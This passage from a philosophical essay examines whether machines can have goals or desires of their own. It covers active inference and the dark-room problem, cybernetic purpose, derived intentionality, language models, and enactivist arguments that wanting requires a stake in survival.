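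This deals with the complaint that the predictions are too rigid, but the theory now relies on precision to explain nearly everything. We would naturally say that the striker's political expectations prevail because she cares about her cause. A theorist who has dropped desires from the theory can't say that, and needs another explanation of what raises the precision of those expectations. Junker and colleagues warn against imagining a small agent inside the brain that adjusts precision as it sees fit, since the theorist would then have to explain what that agent wants.

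Van de Cruys and colleagues call the predictions that get people out of dark rooms optimistic. During a famine, for example, the brain keeps predicting adequate blood sugar, so the person keeps looking for food. Sun and Firestone, in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, object that a prediction is optimistic only if it matches what somebody wants. Predicting a feast with friends is optimistic for most people, but not for an ascetic who wants to meditate alone. Defining optimism by survival would not help, because the day of solitude the ascetic hopes for does little to keep him alive. They also imagine a better dark room, with a thermostat and a drip that supplies exactly what the body needs. A creature that expected only a healthy body should be happy there, but most people would still want to leave.

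The idea that predictions bring about what they predict faces a harder case. A man going out for the evening predicts that he will drink too much, so he takes less cash and asks his friends to stop him. If the idea were right, his prediction should make him drink more, and his friends, who now predict the same thing, should encourage him to drink.

A supporter of the prediction-only view can answer that only certain predictions move the body. For Van de Cruys and colleagues, these are precise predictions about the body's own position and movement. On this account, a man who gloomily predicts that he will drink this evening isn't made to drink by that prediction, because he has not yet predicted the feel of a glass in his hand. But this answer divides predictions into those that move people and those that only inform them, which is very close to the old distinction between desires and beliefs.

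In *Curious Inferences*, Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020) argue that a brain that reduces its errors over the long term will be curious and leave the dark room, because what it learns outside improves its later predictions. This probably explains much of what children and animals do. But as Sun and Firestone point out, it doesn't explain why a dying patient finally takes the trip she always wanted, since she has little time left to use what she learns. Nor does it explain why people replay a favourite song.

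### Going out for food: a worked example

Since 2015, Friston and others have developed a version of the theory in which the agent compares possible courses of action before it acts. It scores each one by its expected free energy, and usually takes the one with the lowest score:

expected free energy = ambiguity + risk

Ambiguity is roughly how much uncertainty a course of action would leave, so this term favours exploring. Risk is how far the outcomes that the agent predicts are from the outcomes that it prefers. A preference here takes the form of a probability. The formula for risk is

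risk = Σ Q(o) ln[Q(o) / C(o)]

where Q(o) is the probability of outcome o if the agent takes this course, and C(o) is its preferred probability.

Leave ambiguity out, and suppose that an agent in a dark room can end the day either fed or hungry. If it stays in, it will certainly be hungry. If it goes out, it has an even chance of finding food. Suppose also that "fed" has a preferred probability of 0.9, which leaves 0.1 for "hungry". Then

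risk of staying in = 1 × ln(1/0.1) = 2.30

risk of going out = 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.51

The agent goes out. If we swap the two preferences, staying in has a risk of ln(1/0.9), or 0.11, while going out still has a risk of 0.51, so the agent stays in and starves.

| Preferred probability of "fed" | Risk of staying in | Risk of going out | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
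| 0.9 | 2.30 | 0.51 | Goes out |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0 | Goes out |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.51 | Stays in |

In every row, the agent predicts that it will go hungry if it stays in the room and that it has an even chance of finding food outside. Only the preferred probabilities differ, and they determine whether it leaves. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* likewise attributes the agent's leaving the dark room to its prior preferences.

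The middle row shows that a preferred probability is not quite an ordinary desire. An agent with no preference between eating and starving still goes out, because going out gives an even chance of each, which exactly matches its preferences. It goes out whenever the preferred probability of "fed" is above 0.2. With a preferred probability of 0.9, a guaranteed meal has a risk of 0.11 and a 90% chance of a meal has a risk of zero, so the formula favours the less reliable restaurant, which few hungry people would choose. This happens because the formula treats a preference as a statement of how often something should happen. A modeller can make the effect tiny by raising the preferred probability to 0.999.

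### Is a preferred outcome a desire?

In their 2022 textbook on the theory, Thomas Parr, Giovanni Pezzulo and Friston describe this approach as replacing value with prior belief. They read the number 0.9 as a belief that the agent will end up fed. Junker and colleagues argue that this misdescribes their own model. In the mathematics, any probability distribution is called a "belief", so we can't tell from the name what the distribution does. The usual models store what the agent knows about its surroundings in two tables, A and B, and its preferred outcomes in a third, C. The agent's observations change A and B but usually not C.

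Junker and colleagues imagine an agent that prefers seeing red but finds only blue wherever it goes. It learns to expect blue but still prefers red, which fits Hume's distinction between belief and desire.

The critics are right on one point, because prediction alone did not get the agent out of the room. The theorists who solved the problem added something that works much like a desire. But this addition counts against the claim that computational models leave motivation out. Table C represents an outcome and disposes the agent to bring it about, which is what the most widely held theory of desire requires. Carruthers would probably call it a mere goal state, since it contains no pleasure. In 2025, Murayama and Jach asked psychologists to look for the computations behind motivated behaviour, and they could cite the comparison of Q with C as one candidate.

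A separate table also makes it easier to describe people whose desires don't affect what they do. The patients in the grip experiment, for example, could have a normal table C that no longer affects how hard they squeeze. Their condition is harder to describe on the optimistic version, because a desire there is a prediction precise enough to move the body, and one that doesn't move the body would barely count as a desire.

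Even a model that fits behaviour perfectly may not describe how the brain produces it. Klein (2020) illustrates this in *Predictive Processing*, an unpublished letter, with someone who opens the front door and sees an elephant. If the brain's error signal shows only that a guess was wrong, the brain has to try one guess after another. If the signal carries the whole difference between the guess and the elephant, the brain could have sent a description of the elephant in the first place. Errors are often a slow or inefficient way to control behaviour, and an animal facing a lion needs to respond quickly. So a hungry animal might behave as the formula for risk predicts while its brain uses something more like a drive. The philosopher Mohan Matthen argues in *Hunger, homeostasis, and desire* that hunger is itself a basic desire to eat, which would leave no need to derive it from a prediction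 about being fed.

The model also has to get its preferences from somewhere. In simulations that Noor Sajid and colleagues published in 2021, agents learned their preferences the same way they learned facts, by counting what they observed. Junker and colleagues compare this to a visitor to an Italian village who picks dishes at random, notices he has had spaghetti slightly more often than anything else, concludes he must love it, and orders it every night for the rest of his life. Sajid and colleagues acknowledge that agents in their simulations came to prefer obstacles if they met them more often than the goal.

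People can decide that they dislike a dish after one mouthful. To copy this, the model would need a signal that the food was bad, separate from the signal that it arrived. Reward learning already has one. Without such a signal, somebody has to fill in table C by hand, as in the dark room example, where the designer chose the number that represented the agent's preference for being fed.

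## Can a goal given by a designer belong to the machine?

A designer who writes a preference for food into a program gives it something to act on. Critics doubt that the preference then belongs to the program. In an argument that began with weapons, they say the goal is derived, meaning that the system has it only because someone else designed or instructed the system to have it, or interprets the system as having it.

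### Purpose as feedback

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the short and influential essay *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) to this work. The essay calls behaviour purposeful if we can interpret it as directed towards a goal, meaning a final condition in which the behaving object stands in a definite relation to some other object or event. A clock doesn't qualify because it runs in an orderly way but has no final condition to reach, and a gun doesn't because someone can fire it at random. But the essay describes a torpedo that seeks its target as "intrinsically purposeful".

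The torpedo works by negative feedback, which means that its distance from the goal controls what it does next. Suppose it points 8 degrees to one side of a ship and corrects its course at each step by k times the error. Then

new error = (1 − k) × old error

If k is 0.5, the errors are 8, 4, 2, 1 and the torpedo settles on the ship. If k is 2.5, the errors are 8, −12, 18, −27 and the torpedo swings further off each time. Rosenblueth and colleagues noticed a similar pattern in patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps control movement. When these patients lift a glass of water to their mouths, the hand swings more and more widely until the water spills. The researchers concluded that the same analysis of behaviour applies to machines and living things, and that nobody had yet found a difference in kind between them.

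A thermostat fits their definition fairly well if we count it and the heater as one system, though they didn't discuss thermostats. When someone opens a window, the room cools and the heater runs for longer. *Folk-Psychological Explanations* uses a thermostat to illustrate how belief and desire fit together. The thermostat "wants" the room to be warmer, "thinks" that closing a switch will achieve this, and closes it. The quotation marks are in the original.

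The philosopher Richard Taylor thought that this account treated far too many things as purposeful. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), he pointed out that the 1943 essay defined behaviour so broadly that even a motionless object "behaves" when things move around it. He also imagined a ship hauling in a torpedo by a rope tied to its nose. The rope pulls the torpedo back whenever a wave knocks it off course, and the torpedo ends up at the ship, so it seems to have the ship as its goal. Wiener and his colleagues could reply that the ship does the work here, and that they counted behaviour as purposeful only if the object supplied its own energy. But a critic could give the torpedo a motor and use the rope only for steering.

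Rosenblueth and Wiener wrote *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior* in reply to a critic, complaining that there was "little, if anything, in our paper to which he does not emphatically object". In one example, quoted in *The Engineering of Purpose*, a car follows a man along a road to run him down. They asked what important difference it makes to the analysis of the car's behaviour whether a person or a mechanism is steering.

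Suppose two drivers steer at a man, one wanting him dead and the other wanting to hit him. If he dies of a heart attack when the car is ten metres away, the first driver can brake, while the second may carry on. Their purposes differed all along, although the car's path was the same until then. It is harder to say what goal a simple mechanism has. If a heat-seeking missile turns away from an aircraft to follow a flare, it has either missed its goal or achieved it, because its goal may be to reach the hottest thing in view. The air force will say that the missile missed, but it is judging the missile by what the air force wanted.

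Taylor suspected that people can't identify the goal of a lifeless object without tacitly bringing in human purposes, and the philosopher Hans Jonas later complained that feedback devices have no needs of their own. Taylor's objection counts against the claim that feedback is enough for purpose in the full human sense, but it doesn't show that the missile has no goal. If a goal is a state of affairs that organises a system's behaviour, the missile has one, since it changes course when the aircraft does. The thermostat is a borderline case, because it can run the heater for longer but has no other way to warm the room.

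### Thirsty people, thirsty lawns and French sentences

In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), the American philosopher John Searle used three remarks about thirst to draw the distinction behind the charge that a machine's goals are merely derived. Someone who has drunk nothing all day says that he is thirsty. He says that his lawn, which nobody has watered for a week, is thirsty too, and that the French sentence "j'ai grand soif" means "I am very thirsty".

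Philosophers use the word intentionality for the way that a thought, wish or sentence is about something. The man's thirst has it whatever anyone else thinks of him. The lawn doesn't have it, and the remark about the lawn is a metaphor. The French sentence really is about thirst, but only because French speakers use it that way. If a machine's goal is like the lawn's thirst or the sentence's meaning, the goal isn't the machine's own. As an argument:

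1. A goal belongs to a system only if it does not depend on somebody else's purposes or interpretations.
2. Every goal of a machine depends on the purposes or interpretations of its designers or users.
3. So no goal belongs to a machine.

"Depend" can mean two things here. A French sentence depends on French speakers because its meaning consists in how they use it. A young woman's ambition to become a surgeon may depend on her mother in the weaker sense that her mother talked her into it. The ambition is still the daughter's, and she could keep it after her mother's death.

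So if the first premise is about what caused a goal, it is false. If it is about what the goal consists in, the second premise needs an argument, because a missile will keep chasing an aircraft even if everyone who built it has died. Searle's argument was that nothing in physics makes a process a computation, and that it becomes one only when somebody assigns meanings to its states. But the missile turns towards the aircraft whether or not anyone calls this a computation. The claim that it is pursuing aircraft rather than heat may require an interpreter.

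### Keshet's argument about language models

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, applies the distinction to language models. If someone thinks there is a dog in the yard and there isn't, that person is mistaken. If a thermometer shows 22°C in a cold room, it is not mistaken but broken, because the reading means something only to the people who use it. Keshet thinks that a language model's output is like the thermometer's, and argues as follows:

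1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself to what it does.
2. Commitment requires intrinsic intentionality (the kind that needs no outside interpreter) and the ability to regard one's actions as one's own.
3. Language models have neither.
4. So language models are not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

He also identifies this kind of agency with the free will that responsibility requires.

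Much of Keshet's case concerns how models produce text. At each step, a model calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Although the same question can therefore get different answers, which may look like choice, Keshet argues that "randomness introduces indeterminacy, not authorship". He says much the same of models that write out several solutions and keep the most frequent one, since they don't recognise any solution as supported by reasons. He adds that a model may tell one user to keep promises and help another justify breaking them, without treating either answer as binding.

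Keshet is right that randomness isn't choice, but a model could work towards a goal even if it had no randomness and always took the most probable token. His conclusion is also about responsibility, which requires more than having a goal. A cat chasing a mouse has the goal of catching it, but nobody blames the cat for the mouse's death, and the cat may not see its actions as its own. Only Keshet's claim that a model lacks intrinsic intentionality bears on whether it has goals.

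Keshet's support for that claim is weaker. He says that models learn by predicting human text and that their own samples play no part in training. This describes the first stage, but developers often then train a model by reinforcement on responses it has generated. He also allows that intrinsic intentionality may have a physical basis, so describing a model as a physical or statistical process can't be enough to show that it lacks such intentionality. He answers functionalists by saying that matching a person's inputs and outputs does not make a system's states meaningful to it. Many functionalists would agree, because their theory is about how a system's internal states are connected.

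### Evolution and the vending machine

People's thirst is their own even though it came from natural selection, so an outside origin alone doesn't make a goal derived.

A critic can answer that people haven't borrowed their thirst from anyone, because natural selection, unlike an engineer, has no purposes. But it's hard to see why the engineer's purpose should matter so much. If a factory built a robot and a freak series of accidents produced an exact copy of it, the two robots would respond to every obstacle in the same way, yet on the critic's view only the accidental one could own its goals. Similarly, if parents chose an embryo's genes so that their daughter would love music, and she did, the love of music would still be hers.

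This refutes the argument as a claim about where goals come from, but it does not refute the other version. The critic can still say that, if nobody interpreted them, human thirst would be about water and a machine's goal would be about nothing.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett denied that human minds have this advantage. In a 1987 essay, he described a drinks machine that accepts American quarters and is moved to Panama, where it also accepts a local coin of the same size and weight. Accepting that coin would have been an error in the United States, but it is correct in Panama, where the owner wants the machine to take it. The machine's job has changed, although nothing inside it has. Dennett thought that human brain states also get their meaning from the jobs they do, and that no deeper fact inside the head settles what they are about.

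Daniel Dennett imagined someone who wants to survive in a frozen capsule until the twenty-fifth century and builds a robot to protect it. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger and perhaps bargain with other robots, in circumstances its builder could not foresee. Its goals derive from the builder's wish to survive. But the biologist Richard Dawkins had described animals, including people, as survival machines for their genes. Dennett argued that if the robot's goals are merely derived, so are ours, and that ours are the most real goals we know of.

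Searle's defenders can object that borrowed meaning has to come from something that already has meaning, and that natural selection means nothing by what it does. Dennett accepted that selection understands nothing, but thought it could still give part of an animal a job that the part can do well or badly. Keshet makes a different objection, that treating a system as if it had beliefs may help us predict it but does not show that it has any.

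Dennett's reply answers the argument only for people who accept his account of human minds. Someone who is more certain of being thirsty than of any theory of meaning can take the comparison as a reason to reject that account. To persuade everyone else, Dennett's critics now have to explain what makes human thirst underived, which Searle's three sentences illustrate but do not explain.

### Can training give a network its own functions?

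A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function, because pumping helped animals with hearts survive and reproduce. A heart that stops pumping has failed to perform its function, even if no one knows what hearts are for. Selection can therefore provide a standard of success that doesn't depend on an interpreter. Philosophers such as Ruth Millikan use this idea to explain how parts of a mind can represent things correctly or incorrectly.

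In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein compare the training of a language model to natural selection. Training changes a network according to how well it performs, so the processing that remains is there partly because it helped the network perform well. If that is enough to give the processing a function, then the function depends on the network's history and not on what anyone now thinks of it.

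A missile might be controlled by a network that learned by chasing simulated aircraft. If the training included flares, and the network scored only when it ignored them and reached the aircraft, then following a flare in flight is a failure by the standard of its training, even if the air force no longer cares whether it hits the aircraft. If the aircraft was always the hottest thing in the simulation, the training history doesn't determine whether the network's function was to reach aircraft or to reach heat. The same problem also arises for functions produced by natural selection. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether a frog's brain represents flies or small dark moving things, since in the frog's pond these were usually the same.

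Training and natural selection also differ in other ways. Natural selection acts on a population whose members reproduce at different rates, while training usually adjusts a single network repeatedly, which makes it more like learning. This difference hardly supports the critic's case, because people own many goals that they learned.

A goal can belong to a machine even though developers chose what to score, whereas nobody chose the conditions that made thirst useful. Dog breeders selected sheepdogs for herding, but a sheepdog that rounds up the children at a birthday party isn't following anyone's instructions. The breeders' choices explain why dogs like this exist, and the dog still has the goal of keeping the children together.

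Evolution and training also differ in what the selected behaviour did for the system, and this difference is harder to dismiss. Thirst spread because it kept animals alive, whereas training keeps a network's processing because it improved a score. Scoring well doesn't help the network last longer or recover from damage. A critic can therefore say that training gives the network functions but no way to benefit from performing them.

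The parallel between training and natural selection answers the argument as stated, because it describes how a trained network's standard of success could depend on its own history rather than on somebody's interpretation. A function alone is not a goal, since a heart has the function of pumping blood but can't try another way of moving it. But a system that also changes its methods to fulfil its function has a goal in a stronger sense than Taylor's torpedo on a rope.

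The reply applies only to goals that have a history of selection. A thermostat's setting has no such history, and neither does a goal that a programmer typed into the General Problem Solver. Training has shaped a language-model agent's disposition to follow requests, but when a user asks it to book a particular flight, that goal may never have come up in training.

Selection may not be necessary for owning a goal either. The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and by chance creating an exact physical copy of himself. The copy has no evolutionary past, so on the selection theory its first thirst isn't about anything, even water. Many people find this hard to believe. If they are right, ownership can have some other basis, and the critic can't rule out machines just by showing that they have the wrong history.

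### What does the machine lack?

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) defend the view that ChatGPT is a complete cognitive agent. They call much of the opposition a "Game of Lacks", in which a critic names something ChatGPT is missing, such as intrinsic intentionality, and concludes that it has no mind. They argue that the critic has to show both that the missing thing is necessary and that people have it.

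Keshet says that a person's thoughts are meaningful for that person. He could mean that people use their thoughts to guide what they do, but a machine can use its internal states in this way too. He could also mean that people are conscious of what they think and want. In that case the argument needs a further premise, that a goal can belong only to a conscious system, and many philosophers hold that even human desires can be unconscious.

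Cappelen and Dever also criticise people who infer that a language model is "just" a text predictor because it predicts text. A hundred-dollar bill is dyed linen and cotton, but it's also worth a hundred dollars. Some critics add that text prediction fully explains everything a model does. Cappelen and Dever reply that if "everything" includes understanding a question, these critics have granted that the model understands. If it doesn't, they have assumed what they set out to prove. Keshet's argument is open to this reply, because he says probabilistic mappings from input to output fully characterise how the models operate. Even if a biologist could one day describe a thirsty woman completely in terms of cells and chemicals, she would still be thirsty.

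The banknote is a poor example for showing that machines own their goals. It is worth a hundred dollars only because people treat it as money, so its value is as derived as the meaning of a French sentence. Cappelen and Dever's example of John Conway is better. He was made mostly of water, but he was also a great mathematician, and that didn't depend on what anyone thought of him. The two cases show that a full list of a thing's ingredients doesn't settle what else is true of it, but they don't show whether a language model is more like Conway or the banknote. This reply only shifts the burden to the critic, who now has to say what the model lacks and why it matters.

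### Can a machine make a goal its own?

Someone who grew up expecting to join the family firm may think it over at thirty and decide either to join or to teach instead. Either way, we would probably call the resulting goal her own, although her parents gave her the original one. This suggests that owning a goal depends on being able to form new goals or revise old ones, wherever the old ones came from.

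In a 1947 lecture, Alan Turing described a machine that would change its own instructions until its operators no longer recognised them, though it might still produce the results they wanted. He compared it to a pupil who has learnt much from a master but has added much more by his own work. Turing offered this as a sign of intelligence, but one might similarly argue that a goal given by a designer becomes the machine's own once the machine has reworked it.

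Forming new goals can't be enough by itself to make a machine's goals its own, since even the General Problem Solver forms them as steps towards the goal that somebody typed in. Changing the top-level goal isn't enough either. If a thermostat had a part that turned its dial to a random temperature every hour, nobody would think the new settings belonged to the thermostat any more than the old ones did. Keshet's remark about randomness and authorship applies here too.

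The change would have to happen for a reason, such as a conflict with another of the system's goals. For example, a delivery robot that has to arrive quickly and keep its cargo of eggs intact could find that speed breaks the eggs, and permanently give speed less weight. The robot would be using one goal from its designer to revise another, but the woman who became a teacher also relied on values she got from somewhere, perhaps from the same parents. Nobody can choose all their values from scratch, since they would have no values to choose by, so a critic who demands this of machines is setting a test that people also fail.

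The proposal therefore offers a plausible way for a system to come to own a goal that someone else gave it, but it doesn't explain every case of ownership. A newborn can't examine its hunger or decide to care about something else, but the hunger still belongs to the newborn.

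## Must a system have something to lose before it can want anything?

A newborn that gets no milk will die, which may be why its hunger so plainly belongs to it. Some critics turn this into a general rule. They hold that a system can want something only if it has a stake, meaning that something can go well or badly for the system itself. In full, the argument runs:

1. A system can want something only if it has a stake.
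2. A system has a stake only if it is vulnerable and has to act to keep itself going.
3. Computer programs don't have to act to keep themselves going.
4. So computer programs can't want anything.

This is probably the best case for the strong objection, because it offers a possible explanation for why computation is never enough to make an outcome matter. But critics disagree about what kind of vulnerability the second premise requires.

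### Needs and relevance

The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought that computers could not be intelligent because they lacked needs. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he argued that people know what is relevant to a situation because they need things from it.

He drew on Satosi Watanabe, a researcher in pattern recognition, who had argued that any two objects have the same number of properties in common. Suppose the only objects are a tomato, a cucumber, a fire engine and a lawn, and every possible group of them counts as a property. "Red", for example, is the group containing the tomato and the fire engine. There are 16 possible groups, counting the empty one. Exactly four contain both the tomato and the cucumber, and the same number contain both the tomato and the lawn. If we only count shared properties, a tomato is no more like a cucumber than like a lawn. Somebody has to treat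 "edible" as more important than "either a tomato or a lawn", which hungry people do without trying.

An engineer could give a computer a list of objectives and specify how much each one matters. Dreyfus thought this would fail because a program checks its list at set intervals, while a person's interest in a goal shapes what she notices at every moment. He made the same complaint about Simon's interrupts, which let an "emotion" interrupt a program's work but not guide it.

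Dreyfus also denied that people start with a list of needs. He thought they feel restless, try things, and learn what they needed when something satisfies them. For example, a man who falls in love comes to need a particular woman he didn't need before they met, yet looking back, he feels that he had lacked her all along. Dreyfus, following the philosopher Samuel Todes, called this a creative discovery.

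The complaint about lists was fair in 1972 but is weaker now. A network trained by reinforcement usually has no separate list, since training changes how it processes every input. In homeostatic reinforcement learning, the value of a meal also depends on the state of the simulated body. The point about creative discovery is harder to answer, because Emery, the simulated rat, could never discover a new need.

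Language models are a problem for the argument from relevance. They usually pick out the relevant part of a question, although they don't get hungry. A defender of Dreyfus can say that they learned what is relevant from the writing of people who do. This is plausible, but it means that a system can recognise what matters to others without anything mattering to it. So we can't infer that a machine has needs from its good sense of relevance.

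Dreyfus accepted that a being with needs could be artificial. The preface to his book quotes him as saying that people could in principle build an artificial embodied agent from components sufficiently like those of a human being. He doubted that they could do it with a digital computer.

### "Computers don't give a damn"

The philosopher John Haugeland thought the trouble with artificial intelligence was that computers "don't give a damn". He made this point in a 1979 essay about understanding language, using one of Aesop's fables as an illustration. A snake kills a farmer's son, and the farmer cuts off the snake's tail. The snake then attacks the farmer's animals. The farmer brings it food and proposes that they forget the past, since they are now even. The snake refuses, because neither of them will ever forget what they lost.

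Haugeland thought that to get the point, a reader has to know what it is to lose something irreplaceable, as well as facts about snakes and farms. He concluded that only a being that cares about who it is over time can care about guilt, self-respect or death, and that only such a being can really read. He was not hostile to the computational theory in general, and in *Semantic Engines* he called it "the single most important theoretical hypothesis in psychology".

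For Haugeland, what people have to lose is a life they care about as a whole, and someone who is physically safe can still lose their self-respect. But the fable is weak evidence that computers have nothing like this to lose. A language model can explain why the snake refuses, and a reader doesn't need to care about anything to understand the story in that sense. If understanding instead means being moved by the story, the fable only illustrates the claim that computers don't care, and that claim still needs an argument.

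Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, suggests that a language model's lack of material stake in events such as tax rises or job losses could help it reason impartially about justice. He also warns that such models have no direct experience of hunger or humiliation and may reflect the interests of the institutions that built them.

### Jonas and the organism

Dreyfus and the German-born philosopher Hans Jonas both drew on Martin Heidegger, who described people as beings who care about their own existence. Both found Heidegger too abstract. Dreyfus said Heidegger's account explained why things matter in general but not why anyone has a specific goal. Jonas, in a passage that *Hans Jonas' Philosophy of the Organism* (2013) quotes, asked whether Heidegger had ever traced care back to the body and its "concern about nourishment".

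In *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966), Jonas traced wanting back to metabolism, the chemical process by which an organism takes in matter, uses it and gets rid of waste. Unlike a stone, which keeps the same matter, a dog replaces much of its matter over the years and dies if the exchange stops. Jonas saw a kind of freedom in this, because an organism doesn't depend on any particular bit of matter. But it must always find more. He called this condition "needful freedom", and Dheur and Saupe say in *ADN, métabolisme et individualité dans la biologie philosophique de Hans Jonas* that his account of organic life rests on it.

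Jonas argued that feedback devices have no needs because they don't have to do anything to continue existing. Somebody can switch off a torpedo, leave it in a shed for ten years and switch it on again, and it is still a torpedo while it is off. A dog can't stop its metabolism for ten years and restart it, so in Jonas's view it has to keep itself in existence and has an interest in doing so.

Jonas also explained how such an interest could grow into desire. A plant usually touches what it needs, while an animal often has to cross a distance to get it. A lion that sees an antelope far away needs desire to keep it running until it gets there.

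Jonas held that DNA and the nerve cells of higher animals are exceptions to metabolism because their matter stays the same. If he was right, the cells most involved in wanting would least fit his account of where wanting comes from. Dheur and Saupe reject these exceptions and think Jonas's general view is better without them.

A greater difficulty is that a candle flame also lasts only as long as it exchanges matter with its surroundings. It takes in wax and oxygen, gives off gases, and goes out if either supply fails, but nobody thinks it wants wax. Some further difference between the flame and the dog has to explain why only the dog has an interest in continuing to exist.

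### How could staying alive create a norm?

The enactive approach, which Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and others developed, tries to supply that difference. It treats cognition as something an organism does in dealing with its surroundings. One branch, which builds on Jonas, centers on autopoiesis, or self-production. A cell's chemical reactions make its parts, including the membrane that holds it together, and those parts keep the reactions going, whereas a flame has no membrane to repair.

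The step from self-production to norms, meaning standards by which things can go well or badly, runs roughly as follows:

1. A cell exists only as long as it goes on producing itself.
2. Some events help it to continue, as sugar does, while others threaten it, as strong acid does.
3. Which events do which depends on how the cell works, whatever an observer or designer may think.
4. So the cell supplies a standard by which events are good or bad for it.

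Di Paolo (2005), in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, argued that self-production alone doesn't explain how anything could be better or worse from a living cell's own point of view. It provides only an all-or-nothing standard, since a cell is either producing itself or dead, and this leaves no room for being ill, tired or in danger.

Suppose two cells each start with 10 units of stored energy and die at zero. Both drift into poor water, where they lose 1 unit an hour, so after four hours both have 6 units left. One keeps drifting and dies at hour 10. The other detects that its store is falling, swims to richer water where it gains 1 unit an hour, and is back at 10 by hour 8. At hour 4 both cells are alive and producing themselves, so self-production alone doesn't distinguish the cell that treats its energy loss as a problem from the one that doesn't.

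Di Paolo called the missing capacity adaptivity. An adaptive system can detect whether it is heading towards the limits of what it can survive, and it changes course before it reaches them. In his view, this capacity makes health, behaviour and agency possible.

Critics can question whether either condition, or both together, produces a norm. The sun stays in balance for billions of years. If the reactions in its core slow down, the core contracts and heats up, which speeds them up again. Eventually the sun will run out of fuel, but that won't be bad for it. An enactivist can answer that the sun merely settles back into balance, like a marble in a bowl, because it has no process that detects a dangerous trend and responds to it. A thermostat has such a process, but it doesn't produce itself. Enactivists claim that having both features gives something a stake, while having only one does not.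 That could be true, but it needs more support than the observation that living things have both. *Living systems* also denies that the interaction between an organism and its surroundings justifies the enactivists' talk of purposes.

### A robot that guards its battery

Around 1950 the neurophysiologist William Grey Walter built small wheeled robots, which he called tortoises, that could return to a lit hutch to recharge when their batteries ran low. They seem to meet part of Di Paolo's condition, because they detect a falling energy supply and act before it runs out.

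In *Enactive artificial intelligence*, Froese and Ziemke (2009) argue that a body, sensors and motors are not enough to give a robot purposes of its own, because its designers still decide what counts as success. To have its own purposes, they argue, a system must produce and maintain its own identity and regulate its interactions with the world according to what it needs to survive.

The tortoise fails their test because it doesn't make itself. If its battery runs flat, its wheels and circuits stay where they are, and its owner can recharge it next week. Somebody else also chose the limit it stays within. An engineer could reverse one connection so that the robot avoided the hutch, and it would be just as intact, whereas a cell that avoided sugar would soon fall apart.

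An engineer could design the robot so that a flat battery permanently erases everything it has learned, including its map of the house and its way of getting over the rug. The robot would then have something irreplaceable to lose. Froese and Ziemke could reply that it still doesn't produce its own parts, but it is not obvious why that should matter so much. A man whose heart and kidneys have failed can still want to see his brother, even though he may depend on machines that other people run and his own efforts may do almost nothing to keep him alive.

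The man's cells still produce themselves, so his case doesn't refute the enactive view. But it suggests that we judge whether he wants something by how he thinks, feels and acts, without asking how much he does to keep himself alive.

### Machines with vulnerable bodies

The neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio applied this argument to robot design. In *Homeostasis and Soft Robotics in the Design of Feeling Machines* (2019), they noted that engineers usually make robots as tough as possible and proposed making them vulnerable instead. A robot with a soft body and sensors throughout its skin could detect a cut or a squeeze in detail. It would have to keep its internal conditions within limits, and it would judge objects and events by how they affected those conditions. Man and Damasio hoped this would give machines something equivalent to feelings, and a reason of their own to behave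 intelligently.

In *Need is All You Need* (2022), Man, Damasio and Hartmut Neven tested part of the idea with a neural network that sorted pictures of handwritten digits or clothes. What the network recognised could raise or lower the learning rate of its own artificial neurons, so its answers affected the machinery that produced them. The researchers kept changing which label went with which kind of picture. The vulnerable network adapted better than an ordinary one, and its advantage was greatest when the labels changed fastest.

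The toy program worked no worse when its falling fuel number was low. In the newer network, a bad outcome damages the ability to learn, which is closer to what hunger does to an animal. But the experiment measured adaptability, and engineers have other ways of adjusting a learning rate. A network that has almost stopped learning is less useful to the researchers, but critics can still ask whether this is bad for the network itself, and a higher score on the task doesn't settle that question.

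### Seth on feeling and metabolism

Anil Seth, one of the neuroscientists who defended the theory of the predictive brain against the dark-room problem, has since argued that mind may depend on life. His *Conscious Artificial Intelligence and Biological Naturalism* (2025) starts from the brain's task of keeping the body alive. The brain predicts the state of the heart, blood and gut in order to control them, and Seth thinks people experience those predictions as emotions and moods. On this view, feeling bad is roughly how a living creature experiences poor regulation of its body.

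He adds that in living things the regulation has no obvious bottom level. Brain cells have to keep themselves alive while they process signals, so we can't neatly separate what the brain computes from what it is made of. A computer program, by contrast, is designed to be separable from its hardware, so its owner can save a copy, delete the original and run the program on another machine.

This helps explain why a program might have little to lose, but Seth is writing about consciousness. He distinguishes it from intelligence, which he associates with what a system does. So his argument supports the stake condition mainly for people who think, as Strawson does, that desires require consciousness, or that they must include some felt pleasure or displeasure. If a desire can be unconscious, a system might have one without feeling alive. Seth also says that the dependence of consciousness on life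 is plausible but that he can't yet prove it.

### Wanting what doesn't keep you alive

People want many things that have no bearing on their survival, and some that threaten it. An old woman plants an oak that she will never see full-grown. A climber wants to reach a summit even though she knows that one in twenty people who try die. Dreyfus wrote that cultures can change or override even instinctive needs, citing how Christianity came to find goodness in the sacrifices of saints.

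A follower of Jonas can say that such wants grow out of bodily needs, even if they later work against them. On this view, desires like the lion's for food had to exist before anyone could desire a summit. This may be true as history, but it leaves open whether a want still requires the need it grew out of. If doctors could make the climber immune to injury, hunger and aging, she would have no reason to look for food, but she would presumably still want to climb, perhaps even more than before.

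Some enactivists argue instead that a habit or a way of life can maintain itself much as a cell does. A climber's training, friendships and reputation help to sustain one another, and if she stops climbing, she loses that part of her life. This account covers far more of what people want, but it no longer ties wanting to metabolism. If a way of life can have a stake in continuing even when it endangers the body, perhaps a machine's way of behaving could have one too.

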